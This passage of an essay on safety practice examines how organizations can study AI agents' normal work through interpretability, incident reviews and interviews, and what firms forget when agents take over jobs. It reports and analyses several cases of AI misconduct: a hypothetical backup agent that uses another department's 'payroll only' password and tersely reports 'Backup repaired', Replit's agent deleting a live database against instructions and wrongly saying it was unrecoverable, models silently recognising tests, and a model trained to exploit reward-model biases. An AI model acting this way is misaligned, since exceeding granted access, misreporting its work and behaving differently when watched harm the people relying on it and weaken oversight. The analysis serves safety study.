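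One of their experiments bears on whether interviews with agents can work. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Removing the concepts implanted by this training largely undid the improvement. This suggests that, at least in these situations, what the model would have said and what it did had the same source. The result also resembles the case of the nurse who began to count ampoules deliberately after an interview.

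But the paper also implies that interviews can recover only part of what a model does, because most of its activity lies outside this reportable part. Ericsson and Simon described a similar limit in people. If routine work runs mainly on the automatic part, an agent may have least to report about the work that matters most to Safety-II. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this on agents. Their tool also covers only concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists, says that the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions.

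### The argument for replacing the interview

An organization could stop asking agents for their reasons if the reason for an action existed inside the model when it acted, researchers could find that reason, they could describe it correctly, and they could do all this for as many ordinary runs as a study of normal work requires.

In simple cases, there is good evidence that the reason for a model's behavior exists inside the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues swapped those features for ones about California, it answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on that intermediate step. But they also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, and they found several routes at work in almost every prompt they examined. A model's behavior may therefore have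 several partial explanations, as people's behavior often does.

Sometimes a model acts as it does because something did not happen inside it. Claude declines by default to answer questions about people it doesn't recognize, and a familiar name switches that default off. To explain why it invents facts about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but the graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by comparing prompts with a known name and an unknown one, which again requires a guess about what to compare. If the backup agent never considered asking for a new password, researchers may find nothing about that option inside it.

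Researchers can find why a model adapted. The clearest test on an agent comes from Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures*. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step it received a list of the available actions, and in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose one that was not on the list. On a used-car site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist. This usually seemed to happen because the model had settled on a strategy, such as searching, that did not fit the page. This is a failed adjustment, which is close to what Safety-II studies.

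A simple statistical tool could partly predict these errors from the model's activations before the model started its reply. Given one step that went wrong and one that did not, it picked the one that went wrong about 80% of the time. Finding the cause was much harder. The researchers tried to correct the errors by pushing the activations in the direction the tool had identified, and by strengthening or weakening the specific parts of the model that seemed responsible.

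| Change to the model | Invalid actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Push along the direction the tool identified | 85% | 7% |
| Best combination of specific parts | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same combination with one more layer of attention | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| The ten attention units with the most causal effect, and three other layers | 4.4% | 3.5% |

At the model's own error rate, 326 of 1,000 steps would be invalid. The push would correct about 277 of these and make about 47 of the 674 valid steps invalid. The push is useful, but it explains little, and it lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The targeted changes failed, which suggests that no small set of parts produces the error.

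The cause varied from one step to the next. The list of actions generally mattered most, but in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same item earlier, and it could then recover the item from the record of its own actions when the researchers scrambled the list. Two identical clicks can therefore have different causes. Comparisons that work for single questions also fail here. A researcher can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and watch the answer change from Paris to Rome. But when Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's chosen action from the list, the agent made the error they wanted to study in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

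The study covers one small model and one kind of mistake, and larger models might behave more regularly. But some of the difficulty comes from the nature of agents' work, because the record grows with every step and a plan may form gradually over many steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) argues that existing methods are inadequate because they examine one input at a time. It proposes scoring each step by sampling many possible continuations, much as Shen and colleagues did with restarts, and then looking for internal patterns that correlate with good and bad steps.

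Researchers can check whether a description of a model is correct by changing the model and watching what happens, which an interviewer can't do with a nurse, but the check is coarse. In tests on a small model, the readable network that stands in for the original chose the same next piece of text in only 50% of cases. With corrections added for a particular prompt, it matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it may reach the result by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues found that changes had similar effects in the two networks one layer later, but that the effects diverged considerably over further layers.

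Descriptions in words are even harder to check. If a tool reports that the agent was thinking about dogs while it read a recipe, the report is probably wrong, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call such readings false, because nobody can rule them out. Researchers can check a claim about the text the agent read, but they have no independent record of its thoughts.

**The method works for ordinary runs.** Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often see the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, and that the tests take further time. Those estimates are for prompts of tens of words, while an agent's record can run to many thousands. If the engineer chose thirty nights at random and traced one decision from each, she would get seven or eight satisfactory explanations at the success rate for short prompts,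 and probably fewer from long records. These would also be a biased sample, since they would be the decisions that the method happens to explain well.

Access is also a practical obstacle. A firm that rents a model from a provider normally receives its text but not its activations, so it can't use these tools unless the provider runs them. A firm that has the model's files could in principle use the tools that need less computation, such as the verbal descriptions, on every run, but those are also the most likely to invent details. For now an organization can get careful explanations of a few decisions or doubtful explanations of many, while the argument for replacing the interview depends on careful explanations of many.

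### The reason for an action and the history of a habit

When the engineer asks why the agent tested the backup, she may want to know what in this run prompted the check, and the answer may be the line about warnings. She may also want to know how training led this model to respond to warnings by testing backups, or to sometimes test them without any warning.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to please the known biases of the systems that score models during training, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". As the researchers expected, they found features for what the scoring systems liked, and suppressing these changed the answer to "vegetables". But features for ordinary recipe topics, such as herbs, had a stronger influence and promoted chocolate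 directly. Training had apparently tied chocolate to cooking in general, so that part of the behaviour can be explained by the model's training but not by a reason in the usual sense. The researchers could interpret it only because they knew how the model had been trained.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English, and at first no one knew how the model had come to do this. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed this to champagne. They learned the history when they followed up on the descriptions by searching the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English alongside replies still in the original language.

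A nurse can sometimes explain both why she stopped and how she learned to. She stopped because she had five ampoules in her hand, and she may remember the colleague or near miss that taught her to notice. Klein's fire commander remembered the billboard. Training changes a model's internal connections but leaves no episode for it to recall, so nobody can find out where it learned a habit by asking it.

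Safety-II mostly requires the reason for the action, because adjustments are responses to conditions, which an organization can change. The engineer can change the log's contents, extend a time limit, or have the program do the check, but she can't change the training of a model she rents. The training history becomes important when the behaviour does not depend on anything in the run, as with the 6 checks in 20 that took place without warnings. The people who could learn from that history work for the model's developer, and they have the data.

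### Partial and practical uses

Many researchers no longer present interpretability as a full account of why a model acts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their tool's descriptions to generate hypotheses, which investigators then test by other means. In their test, AI agents diagnosing a deliberately corrupted model found the root cause more often with the tool than without it. Aghzal and colleagues count a finding as an explanation only if it can also help improve performance, and cite other researchers' complaint that few findings have yet done so. Their own intervention, a push along one direction, corrects most errors without explaining them, which might be enough for an engineer who only wants fewer errors.

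Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit, so a search that finds no problem should reassure people only modestly. In normal work, an engineer should not conclude that the warnings were irrelevant just because no tool reported them.

The descriptions could still help with one problem in using traces, that agents may behave differently when they think a job is a test. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. These cases were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. Nobody can confirm what the model believed, but a provider that ran the same tool on real jobs could flag the runs in which the agent seemed to suspect a test. A researcher of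 normal work could then exclude those runs or study them separately.

The descriptions may also supply what an agent's reasoning text tends to leave out. Suppose the backup agent runs on a model whose files the firm has. Where the agent read the old password, the descriptions of several nearby pieces of text mention another department's credentials, but the reasoning text does not. This gives the engineer a reason to look at the comment "payroll only", which she might have skipped, and she can replay the run without it. If the agent then uses the password more often, the comment had been deterring it. If nothing changes, either the descriptions were wrong or the agent registered the comment and used the password anyway, and she cannot tell which from the replay.

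## Post-incident reviews when agents took part

An engineer who never reads ordinary traces would probably learn about the old password only after it caused trouble. Software firms then hold a post-incident review, often called a postmortem. Hochstein observed that even people who share Hollnagel's outlook work mostly through these reviews, so a review may be a firm's best chance to examine what its agents normally do.

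### What a good review teaches

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a March 2017 meeting in New York where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared incidents they had caught before a full outage. They belonged to a consortium whose leading members included John Allspaw, Richard Cook and David Woods. The report is named after a snowstorm that delayed many of them from leaving.

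At these firms, one or two experienced people prepare a review by collecting logs and chat messages and interviewing the main responders. A few days or weeks after the incident, five to more than 50 people meet for about an hour. The facilitators present an outline of events, and the responders add what they did and what they were thinking. Like Klein's interviews, the review produces a timeline of what people noticed and believed, and colleagues who were there can correct it.

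One team wanted to install a web server program on a single new test machine. A default setting instead sent the new version to several hundred machines in stages, ten minutes apart, and the program failed to start on them. While the team looked for the cause, it had to work out how many machines it could safely lose. A list of fixes would have covered the default setting, but the review also explained that the site stayed up because automatic updates were broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version. If somebody had fixed the updates on those machines a week earlier, the whole site might have gone down.

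The participants said that reviews often surprise people. Engineers never see running software directly. They see what screens and commands show them and rely on a mental picture of the rest, which is incomplete and goes out of date as the system changes. A review lets them correct that picture.

In "Beyond the Fix-it Treadmill", a 2019 article in ACM Queue, J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, cites survey data in which 91% of respondents considered recording a list of fixes to be the core purpose of their reviews. He then watched twelve engineers at one company for three months and found that they also used the written reports to update their understanding of the company. In one case, an incident happened because a customer support team in another state had been handling many security problems with no way to reach the security engineers. Afterwards the company put the two groups in touch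 and arranged training.

In another case, a security engineer switched off some options in networking software that the whole company shared. Days later, another team updated its own service, and the update caused an outage. The review showed that the security team did not know which versions of its software other teams were using. The security team began tracking those versions, and it now asks teams that stay on an old version why they do. This question fits Hollnagel's approach because it is about ordinary work in which nothing has gone wrong.

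Reed chose a high-performing company, so his study shows what reviews can do rather than what they usually do. Most of the reviews in the SNAFUcatchers report concentrated on technical details and rarely touched on staffing, production pressure or management. After costly incidents they could become "staged events". Firms filed the review reports and hardly anyone read them, and one person called the collection "a write-only memory". Neither Reed nor the SNAFUcatchers consortium measured whether reviews reduce outages.

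### The agent as a responder

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk that InfoQ published in August 2026, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie describes using Claude to respond to incidents that affect Claude. Since about January, he has turned to Claude before his monitoring screens when something breaks. When people ask whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he says no and adds that his team is still hiring. His evidence is a few stories he chose himself, but he has little reason to exaggerate the failures of his employer's product.

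Palcuie divides the work into four steps, taken from a US Air Force colonel's account of how fighter pilots win: observe, orient, decide and act. He considers Claude superhuman at observing, which means searching logs, measurements and code, but he does not trust it to orient, which means working out what the observations show.

Palcuie's best example of observing dates from New Year's Eve, when he asked Claude to look into rising errors on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude searched the last hour of errors and found a fault in the image-processing code. That code had been running for weeks without trouble, so Claude pulled out some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. It then looked up the senders and found about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending these requests that evening. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period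 with the same pattern of email address. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors.

Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team responsible for that code and not called the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. He does not say what that team concluded, so the story is better evidence of how far Claude searched than of whether it was right.

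A review of why this search went well would have to cover the files and access Claude had, as well as the model. Palcuie had written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and colleagues had written another listing the important data tables. Claude could also read the code and the request records from one place. An agent without those files might have stopped at the image fault, as Palcuie says he would have.

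Palcuie's main example of failure involves a cache. Before a model writes a reply, it processes the prompt and stores the intermediate results so it does not have to repeat this work for every new piece of text. These results are large and easy to lose, and when the servers lose them, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On his graph, requests roughly double when the errors begin, and both later fall together.

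Every time he showed Claude this graph, it answered that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He says that a note in the file of standing instructions teaches Claude about this situation, but that it still confuses correlation with causation in the other 99. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recalls Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which do the right thing for the situation they assume and cannot tell that they are in a different one. More servers would have been the right answer if customers had been sending more requests.

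The failure limits what a review can achieve. A person who learns in a review that something else made two lines on a graph rise together may remember this the next time she sees a similar graph. According to Palcuie, Claude retained the fix but not the lesson. The firm can still use the lesson elsewhere, for example by adding a line to the graph for the number of prompts the servers found in the cache.

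The engineers should also test any correction before relying on it. They could replay the start of several past incidents with the new note in the instructions. These would need to include some in which demand really had risen, since a model that now attributes every incident to the cache may miss a real shortage of servers.

One new colleague, two or three months into the job, pointed Claude at the logs of a crash and had the exact line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages. But Palcuie thinks newcomers would immediately accept the capacity explanation because they have never seen the cache fail. Claude's reasons may not protect them from this mistake. Woods cites a study in which AI assistance helped or harmed people depending on how hard the problem was, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint result.

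When Palcuie asks Claude what changed just before an incident, it tends to report that it has found the root cause. He treats its answer as a list of possibilities. If one of them is a recent update that is easy to undo, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall.

### The agent as a witness

Reviewers can question an agent that took part in an incident, as they interview the people involved. The agent's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, as the experiments on self-explanation showed, but reviewers can check its account of what it did against the trace. People also ask agents during an incident what can still be done, and a wrong answer can cause damage before any review begins.

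In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he later wrote that the restoration had worked.

The agent's statement about recovery was a claim about Replit's systems, not an explanation of itself, so anyone could test it by trying to restore the data. People make such claims too. In one of the SNAFUcatchers cases, a supplier assured engineers that its message service was not causing their problems, and its console showed the service as healthy. The engineers moved to a new copy of the service anyway, and the problems ended. When an agent reports that something is impossible, a responder can ask which command showed this, and the answer is a guess if the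 trace contains no attempt.

Motives are harder to establish. In August 2026, METR examined a group of agents' recorded behaviour, reasoning and messages, and wrote only that they seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how a test's scoring program worked.

An agent makes one part of a review easier, because a full trace holds all the text the agent had received by 02:10, while reviewers have to ask the engineer what she knew then. The rest of the timeline still has to come from people.

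Suppose the old password belonged to the payroll department's account. On Thursday payroll changes the password, as it does every month. That night the backup program keeps trying the old one until the account locks, and on Friday, payday, nobody can pay the staff. The reviewers might put together this timeline.

| Time | In the agent's record | What the engineer knew | What payroll knew |
|---|---|---|---|
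| Tuesday 18:00 | No run yet | She will renew the backup's password in the morning | Only payroll uses its account |
| Wednesday 02:10 | The backup's password has expired, and a file marked "payroll only" contains another | Asleep | Nothing about the run |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The run has ended | The agent reported "Backup repaired", so she drops her plan | Still nothing |
| Thursday 16:00 | No run | The backup works | It has changed its password |
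| Friday 08:00 | No run | The backup has failed | Its account is locked |

The agent used a password it should not have used, but other conditions also contributed to the incident. The engineer had a plan that would have prevented it, and two words in a self-report led her to drop the plan. She had told a colleague about it, but the agent had no access to that conversation. Payroll could not see that another program was using its account. A reviewer who wants a single cause will only add a rule against using such passwords, and the other conditions will remain. They could cause trouble with another agent or with a person.

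Firms may be tempted to stop at the rule. The SNAFUcatchers report notes that organizations like to attribute accidents to human error because this blames one person and absolves everyone else. An agent is even easier to blame, since it has no colleagues to defend it and nobody feels guilty about blaming it. It also has no job to lose, so it has one less reason to give a guarded account. But the people who wrote its instructions, gave it access to the disk and decided it could run unattended may well be guarded, and the reviewers need to interview them.

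### Who writes the report

A firm that keeps good records can also have a model write the report. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Hochstein has no objection to using a model for the tedious work of collecting material, but he objects to letting it write the explanation. People discover what they have not understood when they try to explain an incident in their own words, and they miss this if a model writes the text. The model also will not interview the people involved. Its report may describe nonexistent connections between systems and omit ones that mattered, and readers who were not there will accept it.

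Hochstein thinks using models to write incident reports is more dangerous than using them to write code or diagnose faults. Code has to pass tests, and a diagnosis either helps to end the incident or does not, but a bad report has no immediate consequences. This contrast is a little too sharp, because a wrong diagnosis can also appear to work. In the cache incidents, extra servers might well have absorbed some of the repeated work and reduced the errors, and everyone would then have believed the wrong diagnosis. Still, responders get some feedback within minutes, while people writing a report may get none.

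The first argument for generated reports is that people dislike writing them. The workshop participants agreed that reviews take significant effort, that few useful tools exist, and that their firms press them to spend less on reviews. Palcuie gives Claude the chat messages, a transcript of the video call and a template, and gets back a draft he calls readable, convincing and 80% of the story. If drafts take this little work, a firm can write up small incidents it would otherwise have ignored, including the ones somebody caught in time. Models could also read the collections of reports that nobody else reads. Palcuie finds that Claude's summaries are much better when it works from reports people have checked, and he uses the summaries for planning.

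But he also insists that people check the drafts. Claude tends to settle on one cause when there were many, and it lacks the history, such as why a team never tested its fallback database. He has seen unchecked drafts spread through a company, with what he calls "a loss of truth". His team therefore tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure, and does not treat a report as official until someone has resolved every one. This is a sensible rule, but it misses errors where Claude signals no uncertainty. Claude expressed no uncertainty about the capacity shortage, so a report on that incident might have contained the wrong cause with no "todo" beside it.

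Palcuie also supplies evidence for Hochstein's side, perhaps unintentionally. He used to have a less experienced engineer who had played a small part in the incident write the report, to learn how the system worked and what could go wrong. The work was tedious, but the engineer learned by doing it. With a generated draft, the engineer saves time but may miss that lesson, though they could still learn some of it by interviewing people to resolve the draft's "todos".

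Interviews add more when the records capture less of an incident. In a neighbouring post, Hochstein argues that the hardest incidents arise from unexpected interactions between parts that different teams look after, so no one understands the whole and responders have to combine what each of them knows. He doubts that AI tools will solve this problem, because he expects them to struggle where the best people do. The fraud case is some evidence against him, since Claude connected image errors with sign-up records that Palcuie would not have thought to consult, but this information was in databases that Claude could query. Databases often don't include what a colleague believed about the system or said across the desk. The workshop participants pointed out that nobody routinely records face-to-face talk, although every group relied on it.

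The model could reasonably assemble the timeline and mark where the records conflict or stop, while people hold the interviews and write the explanation. Neither Hochstein nor Palcuie compares reports written by models with reports written by people. A firm could do so by taking ten incidents and having a model write a report on each from the records, while people write another from the records and interviews. It could then count the contributing conditions that appear in only one of the two reports. If the interviews rarely added anything, Hochstein's worry would be mostly about what the writer learns by writing the report.

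### Following the automation through an incident

Interviews start with the people who responded, each of whom saw only part of what the software was doing. Mike Rayo has worked on a method that starts with the software instead. He directs the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory at Ohio State, according to AI Frontiers' *Mike Rayo*. Woods summarizes a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues reexamined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents.

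Rayo and colleagues call their method "automation centered process tracing". Ordinary process tracing reconstructs what people noticed as a situation developed, which explanations they considered, and how they chose what to do. Rayo and colleagues traced what the automated systems did as each event unfolded, and asked how this contributed to the trouble or helped or hindered the crew. They looked in particular for mismatches between the aircraft's actual situation and what the people and machines were each doing, and examined how these mismatches grew or disappeared.

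Many of their findings turn easily into questions for a firm that uses agents. The left column of the table summarizes some of them, and the right column lists the matching questions for software.

| What automation can do in flight | What reviewers could ask about agents |
|---|---|
| Counteract or overrule the crew's attempts to recover | Did an agent undo or delay something that a responder did? |
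| Obscure the misbehaviour of another automated system | Did an agent's repair remove a warning that somebody needed? |
| Compensate for a fault until the aircraft is in an unusual state | How far had the system moved from its normal condition before a person looked? |
| Change its configuration without making this clear to the crew | Did the responders know which agents were running and what each could do? |
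| Hand over control late and abruptly | When did a person take over, and what information came with the task? |

In the payroll incident, the second question is the most useful. Without the agent's repair, the backup would have failed on Wednesday morning, and the failure would have reminded the engineer to renew the password. The method would also lead reviewers to the two other systems involved, a backup program that kept retrying and a security feature that locked the account. Neither uses AI. Rayo and colleagues found that connections between automated systems can spread a failure that would otherwise have stayed contained, and that automatic protections can complicate the response. A reviewer who read only the agent's trace would see a short, tidy run that ended two days before the incident.

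Woods also draws from the study the theme that people who monitor automation that monitors other automation need new ways to see what is going on. This applies to a firm where one agent repairs the backup, a second watches for errors and a third drafts the incident report. The reviewers would have to trace what all three agents did, including the one that drafted the report.

The findings are a limited guide. They show what automation can do but not how often it does it, and they come from flights on which something had already gone wrong. Aircraft systems also mostly follow fixed rules, so an investigator can work out how a system would respond to a given faulty sensor reading. With an agent, reviewers would have to replay the decision several times.

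The method doesn't require an accident. A firm could pick a quiet week, list everything its agents did without a person's involvement, and ask the table's questions about each item. On Wednesday morning, when the backup was working and every indicator was green, the question about removed warnings would already have led the engineer to the expired password.

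## What an organization forgets when practitioners leave the work

Reviewing a quiet week this way works only if somebody recognizes which items matter. The engineer would notice the expired password at once because she ran the backups herself for years before the agent took over. Suppose she leaves, and her successor has only read reports that the backup is fine. He may be just as capable, but he has never restored a database while a department waited. The colleague who heard about the password has also changed teams. The firm has lost the engineer's skill and some knowledge that was spread across several people. Researchers have mostly studied these two losses separately, and only some of the evidence concerns AI.

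### Where an organization keeps what it knows

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions when they taught an emergency procedure probably had a good deal of it.

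Much unwritten knowledge is not tacit in this sense. The engineer may know that the storage service slows down on the first of the month because the finance department runs its reports then. She could explain this in ten seconds, but nobody has asked her. A firm can easily save such knowledge by interviewing her before she leaves, but no interview will capture all of her tacit knowledge.

Organizational memory is what an organization retains from experience in its people, routines, records and tools. In 1991 the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed five places inside an organization that hold this memory, plus external archives. The table applies their list to the backup, with invented details.

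| Place | What it holds about the backup | Could the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The engineer knows why storage slows down on the first of the month | Only if she writes it down |
| Culture | Staff ask before they use another department's account | Only if someone turns the habit into a rule |
| Routines | The nightly job copies the data, restores one file and logs the result | Yes, in the script |
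| Structure | Whoever is on call may issue a new password | If it has the duty roster |
| Workplace | Payroll sits across the corridor, so people overhear its plans | No |
| Outside archives | The storage supplier has records of past faults | If the supplier grants access |

Organizational memory is a metaphor, since an organization does not remember as a person does. A routine that nobody follows or a record that nobody opens does little for the firm, which is why the SNAFUcatchers participant called a collection of incident reports a write-only memory.

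### What the technicians told each other

In the 1980s Julian Orr, who worked at the same research centre as Suchman, began to study the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. According to Books in Progress, his 1996 book, *Talking About Machines*, shows that the technicians solved the most baffling faults by discussing them.

*Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) compares Orr's account with later ones. Senior managers assumed that technicians just followed the manual, but it was simplistic and could not cover every fault. When the facts about a machine did not make sense, the technicians told each other "war stories" about similar cases to see whether one suggested another explanation. They trusted these stories because they knew how competent the teller was. The stories left out whatever every technician already knew, so outsiders could hardly follow them.

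A hypothetical story might be about a machine that jammed only on Monday mornings because the office kept its paper in a room that grew damp over the weekend. A manual would cover jams but not that room. Orr stressed that each machine had its own history and setting, and that part of the job was dealing with the customer.

According to a later account by a Xerox researcher, one of the company's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling people not to waste time on war stories. Orr proposed giving technicians radios so that they could talk while working in different places. He deliberately gave none to managers, so that the radios would not be used for surveillance. Some people then considered paying for the radios by employing fewer technicians, which would also have left fewer people with stories to tell. Cox worked from published accounts and had no direct knowledge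 of Xerox. None of these accounts measures how much the technicians' talk improved repairs.

### How quickly organizations forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories. A shipyard needs less labour for each ship as it gains experience, and the usual way to measure experience is to count all the ships it has ever built. That number can never fall, so the method rules out forgetting from the start. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let older experience fade instead:

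experience this month = λ × experience last month + ships built this month

Here λ (lambda) is the share of experience that the yard keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing. If a yard builds ten ships a month and forgets 25% of its experience each month, its experience levels off at 40 ships' worth, because it then loses as much as it gains. If it forgets 4% a month, its experience levels off at 250 ships' worth. Researchers estimate λ from how the labour needed per ship changes as production slows down and picks up again.

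Argote and colleagues concluded that knowledge fades rapidly. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records of American wartime shipbuilding, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found much lower rates of forgetting. Lanier Benkard's study of the Lockheed L-1011, a 1970s airliner, was published in 2000 and gave an estimate close to Thompson's. The monthly rates for ships in the table come from the physicist César Hidalgo, as quoted in kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

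| Estimate | Product | Loss per month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Wartime ships | 15% to 25% | 3% to 14% |
| Thompson | Wartime ships | 3% to 6% | 48% to 69% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | About 4% | About 61% |

Even the lower figures may be too high, because Thompson himself writes that the rate for ships may well be zero. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of costs before and after strikes at two aircraft makers, one of which built the same L-1011. Costs rose slightly around the strikes, then quickly returned to normal. The researchers attribute this to supervisors and managers, who kept working on the assembly line in the strikers' place, and argue that a firm forgets less when its managers know the production work.

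These estimates range from almost no forgetting to almost complete forgetting within a year, so a firm can't use them to predict how much it will lose. The loss they measure would also be hidden if an agent did the work. The shipyards forgot while they were building fewer ships, and the loss showed up as extra hours of labour. An agent keeps producing a backup every night, so the firm's people might forget everything about the job without any change in output until the agent fails or the job changes.

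### The argument for loss

The argument that firms will forget more when agents do the work has four premises. First, much of what people know about the work is unwritten. Second, they gain this knowledge and pass it on by doing the work and talking about it. Third, people who no longer do the work stop gaining this knowledge and passing it on. Fourth, nothing else preserves it. If all four are true, a firm can lose what it knows about a job without dismissing anyone.

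Orr's technicians and the surgeons are good evidence that much of what practitioners know is unwritten, but how much depends on the trade. Software work already leaves scripts, code and logs behind. A firm must also write down enough for an agent to work with before giving it a job, as Palcuie did when he described how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. Handing over the work may therefore be the first time anyone writes some of this down. The firm will probably write down what the agent needs to produce an acceptable result, which may not include what a person would need to take over.

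### Learning when someone else does the work

Matthew Beane's research, published in 2019, supports the idea that people learn by doing the work. He observed surgical training at five sites over two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take part from the start and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do most of the operation alone, so the trainee mainly watches. The robot removes the learner from the work in the same way AI does, though it is not AI itself.

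Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialized in robotic technique at the expense of their general training, rehearsed away from the operating room, and operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than norms and policy called for. A hospital that looked only at these trainees would have concluded that its programme worked. A hospital applying Safety-II would have asked how they learned and found that they succeeded by working around the programme.

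In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published a randomized trial with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. The participants had to write two short programs with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant that answered questions and could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the programs about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

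Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. These subgroups were small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated. The quiz also came right after the task and covered only one library. Still, the largest gap between the two main groups was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an agent.

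The best evidence on the other side comes from customer support. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) summarizes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Those with two months' experience did about as well as workers without the assistant who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled workers gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work declined slightly.

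Part of this gain probably reflects learning, because workers who had used the assistant stayed faster when it was out of service. The support workers read each suggestion but still talked to the customer themselves, so they kept practicing. An engineer who reads "Backup repaired" gets no such practice. Together, the two trials suggest that people can learn from AI help when it explains or demonstrates work they are still doing, and that they learn less when it does the work for them.

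### Skills that people stop using

The studies so far are about people who were still learning, but experienced people may also lose skills they no longer use. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The system marks possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors in the study were all experienced, and they continued to do some examinations without the AI.

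In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations. The researchers suggest that regular use of the system made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

The drop could have other causes, because the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The centres did many more examinations after the system arrived, and the increase may have tired the doctors or included different patients. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than their rate before it arrived. Since such systems usually raise detection, this suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. If the drop does reflect lost skill, the doctors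 lost it in only a few months.

The studies of Beane's trainees, the programmers and the doctors show, at most, what individuals failed to learn or stopped being able to do. None examined what the hospital or firm knew as a whole. The estimates for ships and aircraft are about organizations, but they come from factories without AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much an organization forgets after agents take over a job.

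The closest case is a single incident in *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024), a study of 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub and Slack. An automated system failed, and the responders struggled to restore the service by hand. The company drew the lesson that automating operational tasks erodes human knowledge and makes people rely on the automation. This was one of 50 lessons in the reports. It is the company's judgment of itself, and the study did not compare the company with others.

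People who leave the work do not always stop learning about it. The managers in the strike study normally supervised, but they evidently knew enough to work on the line. They had some familiarity with the work itself, which the engineer's successor lacks. OHS Online's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, a 2026 opinion article that offers no data, suggests that leaders ask what their organization could still do if its AI safety systems were unavailable for thirty days. A firm could find out by having a member of staff run the backup and restore a file by hand once a month. At an hour each time, this would take 12 hours a year.

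### Why firms may train too few people

Economic models of apprenticeship explain why a firm may not protect knowledge that it will need. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo treat apprenticeship as a trade in which novices do simple work in exchange for training. If AI does the simple work, novices have less to offer in return.

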